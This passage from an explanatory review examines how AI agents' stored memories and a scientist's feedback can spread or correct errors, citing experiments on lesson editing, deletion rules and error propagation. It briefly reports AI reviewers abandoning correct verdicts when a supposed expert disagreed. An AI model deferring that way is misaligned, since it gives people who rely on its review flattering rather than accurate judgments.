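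Correction is still preferable to deletion, because deletion removes bad advice without supplying good advice. The agent made the same error in 30% of runs even without the lesson. If the biologist learns that the contaminated batch was number 5 and only deletes her comment about batch 3, the agent will go back to analysing all eight batches, whereas correcting the comment will make it leave out batch 5.

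How the software corrects stored lessons also matters. In Song and colleagues' tests on websites, agents with no memory succeeded 64.2% of the time. Success rose to 70.1% when Hippo only added lessons, and to 72.9% when it could also replace a lesson by adding a new one and deleting the old. But when a model could repeatedly edit and merge existing lessons, success fell to 54.6%, well below the rate with no memory. A single correction by someone who knows the facts is different from a model repeatedly rewriting its notes, so the software should probably keep the biologist's correction in her own words.

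Some software decides for itself what to delete. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that waits until the agent has used a record more than *n* times, then looks at how well those later tasks went. If the score for the *i*th task is *u*ᵢ and the record has been used *k* times, the software deletes the record when

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ) / *k* ≤ *β*

where *β* is a threshold set in advance. With scores from the simulated perfect reviewer, this improved all three agents. The hospital agent's success rose from 38.9% to 42.7%, for example. With scores from a model, it made two of the three worse, and the agent that identified network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

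The rule would be hard to use in science because it requires knowing whether later findings were true, and establishing that for a claimed link between a gene and survival might take years. If the software used the biologist's approvals as scores instead, it would rate a false record that led to convincing findings as very useful and keep it in memory.

Keeping everything in memory can also hurt an agent's later work. Song and colleagues had agents work through a long series of programming tasks. Two existing memory systems helped at first, but agents using them eventually did worse than agents with no memory. After 400 tasks, one system held 270 entries and the other 665. A third system, Hippo, held 83, and the agent using it succeeded on 82% of a fixed set of unseen tasks, 22 percentage points more than with the better of the other two. The researchers suspect that useful entries became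 harder to retrieve and that agents kept retrieving bad ones, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

### How far this applies to a scientist's comments

None of these six papers tests what happens when software stores a working scientist's comments. The Blender experiment used a real person's feedback over successive runs, but the main difficulty was that the comments described the picture and not its cause. The memory experiments are good evidence that agents can follow stored text too closely, but weaker evidence about how closely an agent would follow a scientist's comments.

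Nakayashiki's lessons added nothing to the record, so a model could safely ignore them. A scientist, though, often knows something the agent can't find out. An agent that ignored the biologist's comment about contamination would use bad samples. Making agents more sceptical of their own lessons could therefore do harm if it also made them sceptical of her comments.

Agents may also give more weight to a person's comments, since AI reviewers sometimes abandoned correct verdicts when a supposed expert disagreed. That would increase both the benefit of the biologist's good comments and the harm from her mistaken ones.

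Giving a reason may also affect whether a model follows stored feedback. In one of Nakayashiki's tests, the memory contained an instruction to use the worse tool first, with no reason given. Four of the 11 models often followed it, and the other seven almost never did. But one of those seven, Kimi K3, chose the worse tool 12.5% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure. So a model that rarely follows an unexplained instruction may still act on a mistaken explanation. If the biologist wrongly blames contamination for an odd result, her explanation could make the agent more likely to repeat her mistake.

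A scientist might also leave only a few dozen comments in a year, while an agent can write hundreds of lessons in a few weeks. Her comments are more likely to all fit in the prompt, and she could realistically reread them all. But each comment may affect many projects, and fewer others could contradict it.

Finally, most of these tasks have an answer that the researchers already know. An agent that books a meeting without including its participants has failed, even if someone approves its work. The biologist's agent gets no such signal, so her approval may be the only sign of success it receives.

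### From a wrong approval to later proposals

Suppose the biologist approves the survival finding, and the software stores it as "high activity of this gene shortens survival". The next year, she asks for new projects, and another agent retrieves this record and proposes studying other genes that are active in the same tumours. The study pools data from the two hospitals again, so it finds that several of these genes are also linked to earlier death. Both results come from the same difference in equipment, but the new one seems to support the old one, and she approves it as well.

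Researchers have tested some of the steps in this story, but not the whole of it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A person approves a false finding | Experiments with planted errors, in tasks other than judging research findings |
| The software stores it as a fact | Some designs allow this, but these experiments don't measure how often it happens |
| A later agent retrieves it | On website tasks with a suitable lesson in memory, Hippo selected it 75.2% of the time |
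| The agent relies on it | Tested with customer service, driving and office software |
| The agent's new work repeats the error and goes into memory | Tested with driving; only a correlation for inferred lessons |
| The agent proposes new hypotheses based on the error | Not tested in these experiments |
| The person approves the new finding because it fits the old one | Not tested in these experiments, though pathologists showed false confirmation |

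How far an error would spread depends on how strongly agents rely on what they retrieve. Suppose every new finding builds on one stored finding, picked at random. A share *a* of new findings is wrong when the stored finding is true, and a share *a* + *b* is wrong when it is false. If the software stores everything, the share of wrong findings *e* eventually settles where *e* = *a* + *be*, which gives

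*e* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.20, the error rate rises from 20% to 25% and stops there. This value of *b* matches the customer-service experiment, where agents repeated the error in 50% of runs with the bad lesson and 30% without it. If agents rely much more heavily on stored findings, so that *b* is 0.60, the error rate settles at 50%.

Review before storage helps much more in the second case than in the first. With a reviewer who rejects 70% of false findings and 5% of true ones, about 10% of the stored findings in the second case are false, and the agent's error rate settles at about 26% instead of 50%. In the first case, the same reviewer lowers the error rate only from 25% to about 22%.

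The calculation assumes that later projects draw on all the stored findings equally. In practice, most of a laboratory's projects may start from the same few findings. If one of those is false, nearly every later project could inherit the mistake, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the damage.
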